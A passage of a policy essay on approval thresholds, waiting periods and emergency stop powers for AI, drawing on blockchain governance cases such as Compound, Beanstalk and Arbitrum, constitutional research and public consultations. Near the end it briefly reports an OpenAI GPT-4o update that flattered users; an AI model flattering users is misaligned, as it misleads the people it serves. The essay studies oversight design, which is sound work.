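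For AI, the pattern suggests that the emergency measures most likely to last are those that bother few people. The Fable order had no expiry date but still ended in nineteen days, because it hurt a large American company and its customers. A duty to report certain users, or to give officials early access to new models, would bother far fewer people and could easily outlast the incident that prompted it.

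### The majority needed to continue

An invented example shows how much the renewal rule matters. Suppose an AI restriction comes up for renewal four times, and the official deciding has a 99% chance of renewing it each time, whether or not the danger remains. The restriction then has a 96% chance of surviving all four renewals even if the danger has gone.

Suppose an independent panel votes to renew a restriction 95% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it has passed. After four votes, a needed restriction has an 81% chance of still being in place, and an unneeded one has less than a 1% chance. Because the panel would wrongly drop a needed restriction about one time in five, it should be able to reinstate one quickly on new evidence. The calculation assumes that members make a fresh judgement at each vote, and repeated votes achieve very little if members copy their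 last decision.

*Chadha* limits how Congress could write such a rule. Congress can't reserve the power to cancel a stop order by a simple majority vote that the president can't veto. But it can make an order lapse unless Congress passes a law approving it, since the order then ends without a vote. A 2025 bill on national emergencies, reproduced on Congress.wiki, requires such a resolution of approval and restricts new declarations if Congress doesn't pass one. A president who can now continue an emergency with the support of 34 senators would instead need a majority of those voting in both chambers. Ackerman's escalating threshold would require a larger majority at each renewal.

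The AI Kill Switch Act is looser on this point than the 1976 act, which at least requires the president to publish a notice every year to continue an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could keep a stop order in force by doing nothing. Letting one official issue the order is defensible when hours matter, but after a week or two others have time to vote on whether it should continue.

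## Do slow procedures protect a system or leave it exposed?

Votes and waiting periods take time, and the four views differ on whether that time makes a system safer. People who want wider agreement for serious changes expect a slow procedure to catch bad changes before they take effect. People who would leave decisions to the developer reply that it also delays fixing a fault that is already doing harm.

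AI developers publish too little about their internal votes to settle this question. The closest comparable record comes from organisations that run financial software on blockchains. They write approval thresholds into the software, along with timelocks, which force a delay between approving a change and putting it into effect. Anyone can look up when a vote passed and what it did.

Such an organisation issues tokens that people can buy and sell. Each token usually carries one vote, which its holder can cast or delegate. If a proposal wins enough votes, smart contracts carry it out automatically, even if it contains a mistake.

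### Compound's nine-day wait for a repair

Compound is a lending system where some people deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest, others borrow it, and both groups receive rewards in Compound's own token, COMP. On 29 September 2021, a change called Proposal 62 replaced an equal split of rewards between lenders and borrowers with new ratios. A bug in the change made the software pay some users far too much. That evening, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that Compound Labs, the company that first built the system, had said users' deposits were safe.

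Compound Labs could not switch the rewards off. It had handed control to the token holders, Blockworks explains, with a delay meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code. Every change needed two days of review, three days of voting and two days in the timelock, according to BeInCrypto. Tally, a newsletter about blockchain voting, reported that users drained more money during the wait.

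Members proposed a temporary halt to the rewards and then a proper repair. The halt had to go through the same procedure as a permanent change, so it could not take effect for a week either. Compound cancelled the halt on 6 October and carried out the repair on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared (Compound, 2021). ForkLog (2021) puts the loss at $82 million, although some users returned their tokens.

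The repair passed by 1,037,107 votes to none, so a lower approval threshold would not have shortened the delay, which came entirely from the timetable. Proposal 62 had gone through the same timetable without anyone catching the bug. A waiting period gives people time to review a change, but someone still has to read it carefully enough to find the fault.

Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, did not accept that decentralised control was to blame. Tally noted that a delay lets users protect themselves before a harmful change takes effect, but also hinders recovery after an accident. It suggested that shorter delays might make sense while a few large holders dominated the voting, because a hostile takeover was then less likely. Six months later, an attacker took control of another project's voting in a single transaction.

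### How an attacker borrowed two thirds of Beanstalk's votes

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a price of one dollar. Its emergency procedure let a proposal take effect once it had two thirds of the votes and was at least 24 hours old. The ordinary wait was seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*, an entry in an unsigned database of such attacks.

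In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to an account the attacker controlled. Sophos' *Beanstalk cryptocurrency heist* describes how the attacker disguised it as a $250,000 donation to Ukrainian relief. The proposal was then public for a day. It probably seemed to have no chance of passing, because the attacker had far fewer than the two thirds of votes it needed.

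On 17 April the attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower receives and repays within a single transaction. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, exchanged it for tokens that carried votes in Beanstalk, and deposited them to gain about 79% of the votes. The attacker then triggered the emergency procedure, took the assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept about $80 million by Veridise's estimate, or $76 million according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. Much of the rest went to fees and trading losses. Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) reports that two days after the attack, Beanstalk was offering the attacker a reward for returning 90% of the money.

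Beanstalk's software followed its rules. It checked that the proposal was old enough and had more than two-thirds support, but it counted all tokens on deposit at that moment, including borrowed ones. Omniscia, a firm that had audited the project, also blamed the voting design. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the code in use differed from the code it had audited, and that the developers disputed this.

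A somewhat higher threshold would not have prevented the theft. To control a share T of the votes, a newcomer must deposit T/(1 − T) times as much as everybody else combined, which is twice as much for two thirds, three times for three quarters and nine times for 90%. The attacker got 79% of the votes by depositing about 3.8 times as much as everybody else combined, which would also have met a three-quarters threshold.

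Beanstalk would have been much safer if it had based votes on what people held at an earlier moment, because a loan taken and repaid within one transaction would not have appeared in those balances. It could also have put the 24-hour delay after the vote, instead of before the attacker had any real voting power. Depositors would then have seen that a stranger had won and could have tried to withdraw their money.

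### Arbitrum's constitutional and ordinary votes

Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Its token holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* divides their proposals into two classes.

| | Constitutional proposal | Ordinary proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The constitution, the network's software, new networks | Mainly grants and spending |
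| Votes needed | More for than against | More for than against |
| Quorum | Half of delegated tokens, but at least 150 million and at most 450 million | 40% of delegated tokens, but at least 100 million and at most 300 million |
| Wait after the vote | About 18 days | 3 days |
| Usual minimum for the whole process | 42 days | 27 days |

The long wait before a change takes effect lets users who object withdraw their money first. This protection matters a lot to users who have just lost a vote.

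The DAO requires more participation rather than a supermajority in either class, and it counts only votes in favour and abstentions towards the quorum. This can block a change that hardly anyone opposes. In the vote on Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), a proposal about its emergency committee, 188.6 million tokens were in favour and 77,000 against, yet the total was only 7% above the quorum of 175.9 million. By April 2025, about 4.3 billion tokens were eligible, so the quorum, then 5%, had risen to about 215 million, and the same vote would have failed.

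Arbitrum DAO members therefore considered cutting the quorum to 4.5% to give popular proposals a better chance of passing. In 2026 they adopted *DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation*, which ties the quorum to the tokens that holders have delegated. The change is sensible, but a lower quorum also makes a takeover cheaper. At the price on 2 November 2026, 150 million tokens would have cost about $23 million. Buying that many would push up the price, and other holders could still outvote the buyer if they noticed in time.

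### A nine-vote emergency power in use

A 42-day procedure is too slow to stop an attack in progress, so the DAO also has a Security Council of twelve members, half of whom face election each year. Nine of them can change the network's software immediately, but only in "a true security emergency", and the council must later publish a report justifying the action.

The council needs nine votes for routine upgrades, as it does for emergency ones, but routine upgrades also go through the long wait. Until 2024, routine upgrades needed only seven votes, according to ChainSecurity, which audited the change. The constitution advises against electing more than three council members from one organisation, because four could block any action.

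The council used its emergency power at least six times between September 2024 and October 2026.

| Date | Danger | What the council did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Two flaws that could have halted the network | Upgraded the software |
| 13 October 2025 | A bug that could have made computers disagree about the network's state | Changed one setting |
| April 2026 | A thief held money stolen from Kelp DAO, another project | Froze 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency |
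| 24 May 2026 | A flaw that could have disabled constitutional votes | Blocked the message that would have triggered it |
| Early October 2026 | Increasingly sophisticated attacks on one kind of program | Paused activation of new programs of that kind |
| End of October 2026 | A thief held money stolen from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million Arbitrum tokens |

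Collecting nine votes need not take long. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), the foundation alerted members about the October 2025 repair at 12:23 p.m. and within 22 minutes had set up a joint call that eleven of the twelve were available to join. The change took effect at 2:30 p.m.

In September 2024 the Arbitrum Security Council deliberately delayed acting on flaws it had learned about. According to its *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024), it learned of them on the 18th and had enough signatures on the 22nd, but waited three more days so that people who ran the network's computers could install new software. It released that software without the source code because the code might have shown attackers what to exploit. Members were ready to pause every program of the affected kind as a fallback. The council then published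 the flaws, its reasons and the timeline, which is more than Lutnick disclosed about his reasons for the Fable order.

The flaw of May 2026 was in the slow procedure itself. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 24 May explains that anyone could have sent a message that stopped the network from carrying out constitutional votes. The council could have intervened during the seven days the message would have waited in a queue, or undone the damage afterwards. But a routine repair would have been public for about 18 days before taking effect, and an attacker who read it would have needed only seven. It was reasonable for the council to act first, which it did about 66 hours after the warning.

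The council paused activations in early October in response to attacks on hand-built programs. AI tools had made these attacks more sophisticated. Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* reports that the council kept the pause narrow, letting existing programs continue to run. The pause began with no fixed end date, and the foundation said it would work out with the DAO when and how to reopen activations.

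### When a repair power becomes a power to freeze money

In April 2026 the council froze about $71 million from a $292 million theft, with advice from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. The council briefly changed the network's software so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief, moved the money to a frozen address, and restored the original software, all in one step.

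Members of the DAO mostly welcomed the result, but several were uneasy about the method. In replies to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 21 April, they asked when the council may do this, who may request it, and how soon a vote must follow. One of them, Robby Greenfield, called the scope of the power "effectively unlimited", since nine people who can rewrite the software can impersonate anyone. He also pointed out that Aave, a lending system affected by the same incident, had the opposite problem, because its voters couldn't adjust its safety settings before the damage spread.

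The critics have a good case on the wording. The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical flaw that threatens a network's integrity, confidentiality or availability. A thief who keeps stolen money on a network that is working normally doesn't obviously threaten any of those. The council started by repairing software and moved on to deciding who may keep disputed property, much as presidents have used old emergencies for new purposes. *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written report from Basis Desk, describes how the council used the same method again in October.

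The council left the release of the money to a constitutional vote. Binance asked for the money on 5 November. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December Binance's proposal had 160.6 million votes, just above the quorum of 150 million, and that voting was open until the 4th. If the proposal passed, the release would take at least 18 more days, so Binance would wait more than seven weeks in all. Between 2 November and 3 December the frozen ether lost about $5.7 million in value, and Binance could not sell it, though it might have kept it anyway.

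This is a reasonable way to return stolen money, because voters have time to check who owns it and deal with court orders, but it would be a bad way to correct a mistake. If the council froze an innocent person's account, the owner would have to win over the holders of 150 million tokens and wait at least 35 days, even without the optional steps. A rule for AI suspensions would need a much faster appeal.

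ENS, which runs a naming system on Ethereum, gave its council much less power. ENS's *Security Council* says members are expected to act only against harmful proposals, for limited periods, and cannot propose or amend anything. The council could not have rescued the Kelp money, but criminals who took control of it would gain far less than they would by taking control of Arbitrum's.

Arbitrum has no independent body that decides afterwards whether an emergency was real. The token holders can cut the council's powers or abolish it by an ordinary majority in a constitutional vote. Dismissing one member early is harder, because it takes five sixths of the votes cast and a much larger turnout.

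### What matters besides the percentage

Compound's repair won 100% of the votes and the theft from Beanstalk won 79%. A two-thirds rule would have approved both.

A delay after the vote would have protected Beanstalk from a harmful change but cost Compound money by leaving an existing problem in place. Whether a delay is safe therefore depends mainly on which danger an organisation faces. It often can't know this in advance, so a single timetable for every decision will sometimes be wrong.

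Limiting what people can do quickly is a better answer. If a small committee at Compound had been able to suspend reward payments and do nothing else, it could have stopped the leak on the first evening. An attacker who took it over could have interrupted the rewards but not stolen anything. For an AI developer, this supports letting a few people disable a tool within minutes but making them wait, and persuade others, before they can rewrite the safety policy. Who those people are also matters. Arbitrum's twelve members have public identities and must stand for election, whereas anyone who could borrow enough money for the length of one transaction could vote on Beanstalk's rules.

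These cases can't show how often delays help, because a $182 million theft makes the news but nobody counts the attackers who saw a timelock and gave up.

### Do constitutions last longer if they are hard to amend?

National constitutions offer evidence of how high thresholds work over decades, rather than the days and weeks that blockchain votes cover. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined constitutions since 1789. They estimated that half of all constitutions are replaced within 19 years, and found that those easier to amend tended to last longer.

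Their explanation is that a country which can't amend its constitution when circumstances change may replace it instead. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required every state to agree to any amendment. In 1782, Rhode Island's refusal blocked a plan to let Congress tax imports. A few years later, politicians replaced the Articles with a constitution that needed only nine of the thirteen states to take effect. An AI developer that could not amend a promise, such as a pledge to pause, might likewise replace it with a new policy under another name.

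This evidence is a correlation, and stable countries may be more willing to adopt flexible rules. A constitution that lasts is also not necessarily a good one. Still, the evidence is a reason to be cautious about making every rule hard to change in the hope that the rules will last.

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's formal amendment rule predicted constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning people's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

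Germany and Japan make the idea plausible. One ranking described in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* puts both countries' constitutions in the group that is hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its 1949 constitution more than sixty times, while Japan went at least 75 years without amending its 1947 constitution.

Members' willingness to approve changes can affect the outcome more than the voting threshold does. Suppose a committee has twelve members, each with an independent 50% chance of supporting a change. Lowering the threshold from nine votes to seven raises the chance of approval from 7% to 39%. If the threshold stays at nine but each member's chance of supporting the change rises to 80%, the chance of approval rises to 79%.

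Past amendments are a flawed measure of a country's amendment culture, because the old rule also affected how many there were. Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation, so by this measure the United States has a culture of no amendment, but the requirement for unanimity was a major reason. Where a country keeps a similar rule in its next constitution, some of what looks like culture may be the effect of the rule.

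*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* considers a different explanation, based on how much the people who must agree differ in what they want. If every party wants the same reform, even a demanding threshold is easy to meet. This fits Compound, whose voters all wanted the bug fixed, and it doesn't require a theory of national character.

The threshold still matters, but an outsider can't predict from a nine-vote rule alone how often a developer will change its policy. The developer's record of revisions and how closely its committee members' interests match may be better predictors.

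### Where AI differs from blockchains

Token holders get more votes the more tokens they hold. Young (2021), in *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug*, reports that the largest voters on Compound's repair included Leshner and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These large holders had a good reason to protect the system. They might have been much less careful if the harm had fallen on strangers, as it can when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers.

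The losses in these cases were also financial, so they could be measured and sometimes recovered. Some Compound users returned tokens, and Arbitrum's council froze part of what thieves had taken. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out. A seven-day wait cost Compound $82 million, and the same wait could do far more harm if a model were giving out such instructions. Permanently loosening a model's rules could also do more harm than a bad change to a lending system, so the reasons for both stopping a system quickly and changing its rules carefully are stronger for AI.

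The most important difference between a blockchain and an AI model is that on a blockchain the approved text is the program, so the software carries it out, as Beanstalk's did when it transferred the money. An AI model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its written rules, so a committee can approve a rule that the model doesn't follow. A timelock on the safety policy, like xAI's review of Grok's prompt, would also miss changes that don't go through it, such as retraining.

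For AI, a waiting period is useful mainly as time for testing. OpenAI could not have learned from reading the new text that its GPT-4o update would flatter users, but some of its expert testers had sensed a problem. A better waiting period would begin when testers receive the changed model, apply to retraining as well as edits to the rules, and let the testers extend it if they find something wrong.

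## Whose agreement would make a change legitimate?

An approval threshold is the share of a group that must agree to a change, and the four views also disagree about which group to count. People who want wider agreement for serious changes usually mean agreement from more members of a committee or more of the states in a treaty. People who trust developers would count managers and directors. Supporters of government stop orders rely on officials whom voters can remove, while supporters of limits set beforehand want courts, testers and legislators involved as well.

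Whether a change passes can depend on who votes on it. Suppose a developer wants its assistant to alert the police when a user seems to be planning a crime. The developer's board approves unanimously, 60% of the public approve, and 70% of users object. Under a two-thirds rule, the change passes only if the board decides. Under a simple majority rule, it passes if either the board or the public decides, but fails if users do.

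Asking users would miss some of the people most affected. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The court is the user, but the defendant may get a longer sentence because of its estimate. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that defendants can't inspect the program and can challenge its use only through a general appeal.

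Rost argues that people affected by a decision need reasons they can assess and a practical way to challenge, review and override it. A defendant could have both without voting on every software update. For a system with users in nearly every country, a right to challenge decisions is much easier to arrange than a vote.

### What Anthropic did with 1,000 Americans' votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to accept, reject or skip, and lets them add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant voted on fewer than forty statements, and nobody voted on the finished constitution.

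Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike. The organisers favoured statements with support in every group, which they measured by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 90% of the large group and 50% of the small one support a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although 120 fewer people support it. This scoring protects a minority from a larger group, much as requiring each class's consent would in Ghoroghi's office building.

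The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Anthropic trained one research model on the public's text and another on its own. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's text showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as a sign that more democratic ways of aligning AI are possible. These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but the tests could not show whether Americans would accept the outcome as binding.

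Anthropic did not adopt the public's text for its products, and had not promised to. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. When it replaced that constitution in January 2026, it consulted outside experts but held no public vote.

### How OpenAI used disagreement with its rules

OpenAI has asked the public about the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes initial pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who compared possible answers to sensitive questions. The company checked their preferences against the Model Spec and found that the two largely agreed.

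OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the text. It adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside because they conflicted with its principles or weren't feasible. It also released the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it missed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such work as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour. That description is generous, because OpenAI decided what became of each proposal and no level of public support obliged it to make a change.

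A sample of 1,000 people can measure opinion in one country to within about three percentage points. If the same number were drawn from the whole world, most countries would have a handful of participants at best. Even a perfect sample would show only what people think, not that they had authorised anyone to act for them.

Quick surveys also collect first thoughts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. The instructions averaged 40 words, and the study treats them as "top of mind" preferences. First thoughts help identify what annoys people about a chatbot, but deciding when a model should report its user to the police requires hearing from people who disagree.

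### A constitution that keeps the losing side's text

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose that citizens take a continuing part in writing the rules for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens could propose provisions or contest existing ones at any time. A committee of developers and citizens would decide, and would mark each provision in one of three ways:

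- A settled provision has no serious objection left after discussion. Human rights and absolute prohibitions belong here.
- A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, each with a record of who supports it and why.
- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open, for example when two countries' laws conflict.

An objector who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a recognisable group, and concerns values rather than facts. Suppose Danes disagree about whether a public health chatbot should discuss assisted dying. Under the main wording, the chatbot might give information, while under a minority wording it would refer the patient to a doctor. A hospital could choose the minority wording, or the chatbot could explain both positions. The committee would reconsider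 the question at each scheduled review.

Losing a vote would matter less under this scheme, because the losers' text would stay in the document and could later become the main version. Anyone could also see if the same group lost every time. The scheme can't settle every dispute, though, because a model can't both help with a weapon and refuse.

Beltoft and colleagues ask which changes should need a higher threshold but don't answer. In their computer simulation, every decision needs half the votes on a committee of fifty, with 25 seats for developers and 25 for citizens chosen by lot. Some citizens are malicious and try to insert harmful provisions. When up to 55% of the citizens were malicious, at most a tenth of the provisions ended up harmful in at least 95% of runs. When all the citizens were malicious, nearly the whole text was harmful.

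Much of that resilience comes from assuming that every developer is honest. Giving developers three quarters of the seats made the committee almost immune to malicious citizens, but it also left citizens with less power, as Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation can't address the worry that a developer will loosen its own rules.

The paper did not test other thresholds. However, it assumes that honest members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time and that malicious ones vote the wrong way 95% of the time, which is enough to calculate what a two-thirds rule would do.

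| Malicious members, of 50 | Harmful proposals adopted, 25 votes needed | Harmless proposals adopted, 25 votes needed | Harmful proposals adopted, 34 votes needed | Harmless proposals adopted, 34 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 68% |
| 15 | 2% | 99% | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 25 | 93% | 17% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |

The two-thirds rule blocks almost every harmful proposal even if all 25 citizens are malicious. But with fifteen malicious members, it also blocks nine in ten harmless proposals, because only a few honest members have to vote no by mistake to complete a blocking minority. A committee that expects sabotage would do better to choose its members more carefully than to raise its threshold.

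Requiring only 25 of 50 votes also allows contradictory provisions, since the developers could adopt one and the citizens could adopt its opposite. Requiring 13 votes from each half would prevent that.

The simulated committee was also slow. Even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and 23% of harmless proposals had not made it into the text. Nobody has tried the process with a real model. Citizens' proposals would not bind anyone by themselves, and the committee's decisions would bind the developer only if the developer or a government gave the committee that authority.

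### Does a fair procedure win over the losers?

Psychologists have found that people care about being heard even when it changes nothing. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and had an experimenter set the target. Some students could comment before the target was set, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer affect the target, still thought it fairer than did those who couldn't comment.

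A developer could exploit that result by consulting people and then ignoring them. Greater acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a decision is legitimate unless the consultation could have changed the decision.

Choosing a rule can also change how people behave under it. In 2010 the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman let groups vote on whether to penalise selfish play in a cooperation game. A computer sometimes ignored the vote and imposed an outcome. People cooperated more under the penalty when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after the researchers allowed for differences between those who voted for and against it.

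There is less evidence on the size of the majority. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington assigned 69 mock juries of twelve to rules requiring eight, ten or twelve votes. Juries that needed all twelve votes took longer, and their members thought the discussion more thorough. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (2019) asked Norwegians about imagined referendums on joining the European Union. A larger majority and higher turnout made people more willing to accept the result, but so did getting the result they wanted.

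Other experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, also from 2019, suggest that the outcome matters more than the procedure. If that holds for AI, a supermajority vote will do little to reconcile a business to losing its payroll software. None of these experiments involved shutting down an AI system, and most of the participants had little at stake.

### Votes on requiring 60%

American states let voters decide how much agreement future changes should need. Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* that voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah all rejected proposed 60% approval thresholds in November 2026. North Dakota's measure would have required approval from 60% of those voting on any constitutional amendment, whether legislators or citizens had proposed it. The North Dakota Secretary of State's *Official Ballot Language for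 Measures Appearing on the Ballot* (2026) lists it as Constitutional Measure No. 1, though some earlier lists called it Measure 2.

| State and date | Proposed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2006 | 60% of voters for constitutional amendments | Approved, 58% in favour |
| Ohio, August 2023 | 60% of voters for constitutional amendments | Rejected, 57% against |
| Missouri, August 2026 | Majority in each of eight districts for citizens' amendments | Rejected, 82% against in a partial count |
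| North Dakota, November 2026 | 60% of voters for constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| South Dakota, November 2026 | 60% of voters for constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| Utah, November 2026 | 60% of voters for citizens' tax initiatives | Rejected, about 62% against in unofficial results |
| Iowa, November 2026 | Two thirds of legislators for income tax increases | Approved, 56% in favour in preliminary results |

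Florida's rule passed with less support than it now requires for other amendments. If a committee of twelve can adopt a nine-vote rule with seven votes, the members who lose can object for the same reason. Requiring nine votes to adopt the rule would meet that objection.

Missouri's proposal shows how much it can matter whose agreement is required. KBIA's *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4* (2026) explains that a majority in each of the eight congressional districts would have had to approve an amendment proposed by citizens. If turnout were equal across districts, half the voters in one district, or about 6% of the state's voters, could have blocked it. Supporters said the rule would strengthen the rural voice. Amendments proposed by the legislature would still have needed only a simple majority statewide.

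Despite these defeats, voters sometimes approve supermajority requirements. Ballotpedia, which tracks American ballot measures, counted 26 measures on such requirements between 1912 and 2024, and voters approved twelve. Byrne (2026) reports in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* that voters also approved Iowa's. That rule binds legislators without limiting the voters' own power. The recent results are consistent with voters being more willing to restrain politicians than themselves, though taxes may explain Iowa's result just as well.

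Voters may also have judged the rules by their likely effects on particular issues. Ohio voted on the 60% rule three months before it voted on an abortion rights amendment. About 57% approved the amendment, so it would have failed under that rule. Buchanan and Tullock's argument assumes that people choose a threshold before they know who will benefit, but many Ohioans already had a good idea who would benefit from this one.

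In North Dakota, supporters of the 60% rule said wealthy out-of-state groups could change the constitution too easily. *Is It Time To Call The Legislature’s Bluff?*, a blog post by an opponent, replies that a higher threshold makes campaigns more expensive, so only such groups could afford to win. The post estimates spending by both sides at over $3 million. The House speaker, who sponsored the measure, blamed its defeat on deceptive advertising. A public vote on an AI company's rules could attract heavy spending too, especially from the company.

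### Asking before and after an emergency

Public consultation is far too slow to decide on an emergency intervention. In Ireland's admired public deliberation on abortion law, ninety-nine citizens chosen by lot began considering the issue in November 2016, and voters approved a change in May 2018. By contrast, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos, according to its own source.

The usual reply is that the public can approve the emergency procedure in advance and judge its use afterwards. The essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* proposes having a representative group of ordinary people decide the fundamental rules for AI, with an independent institution in charge, and delegating decisions that depend on context. An emergency procedure fits that division well because the public could decide who may stop a system, for how long and on what evidence,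 and the officer on duty could then act within those limits.

The reply is convincing about who may act but less convincing about how they will use the power, because voters may not foresee uses like the June settlement over future models. Advance approval therefore still needs a narrow list of permitted measures and an expiry date.

Judging an emergency intervention afterwards is hard. In November 2026, 52% of Wisconsin voters rejected limits on public health officials' emergency powers, according to Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional referendums* (2026). Some voters found the wording of the ballot questions confusing. Pennsylvania's 2021 vote on its governor's powers was also close. Close votes like these can change the rules for the next emergency, but they don't establish whether a particular order was justified.

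A panel chosen by lot could do that better if it saw the evidence and heard from the developer, its customers and the people the system had put at risk. It would also need some power over what happened next, such as the power to require two officers to approve the next stop if the last one was unjustified. If the panel could only publish an opinion, the experiment with the students suggests that people might feel better about the procedure without having any more control over it.

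National approval also leaves out foreigners, whom Lutnick targeted with the June order. Congress is unlikely to give them a vote on the next emergency law, but it could let a customer in Canada challenge a stop order on the same terms as a customer in Ohio.
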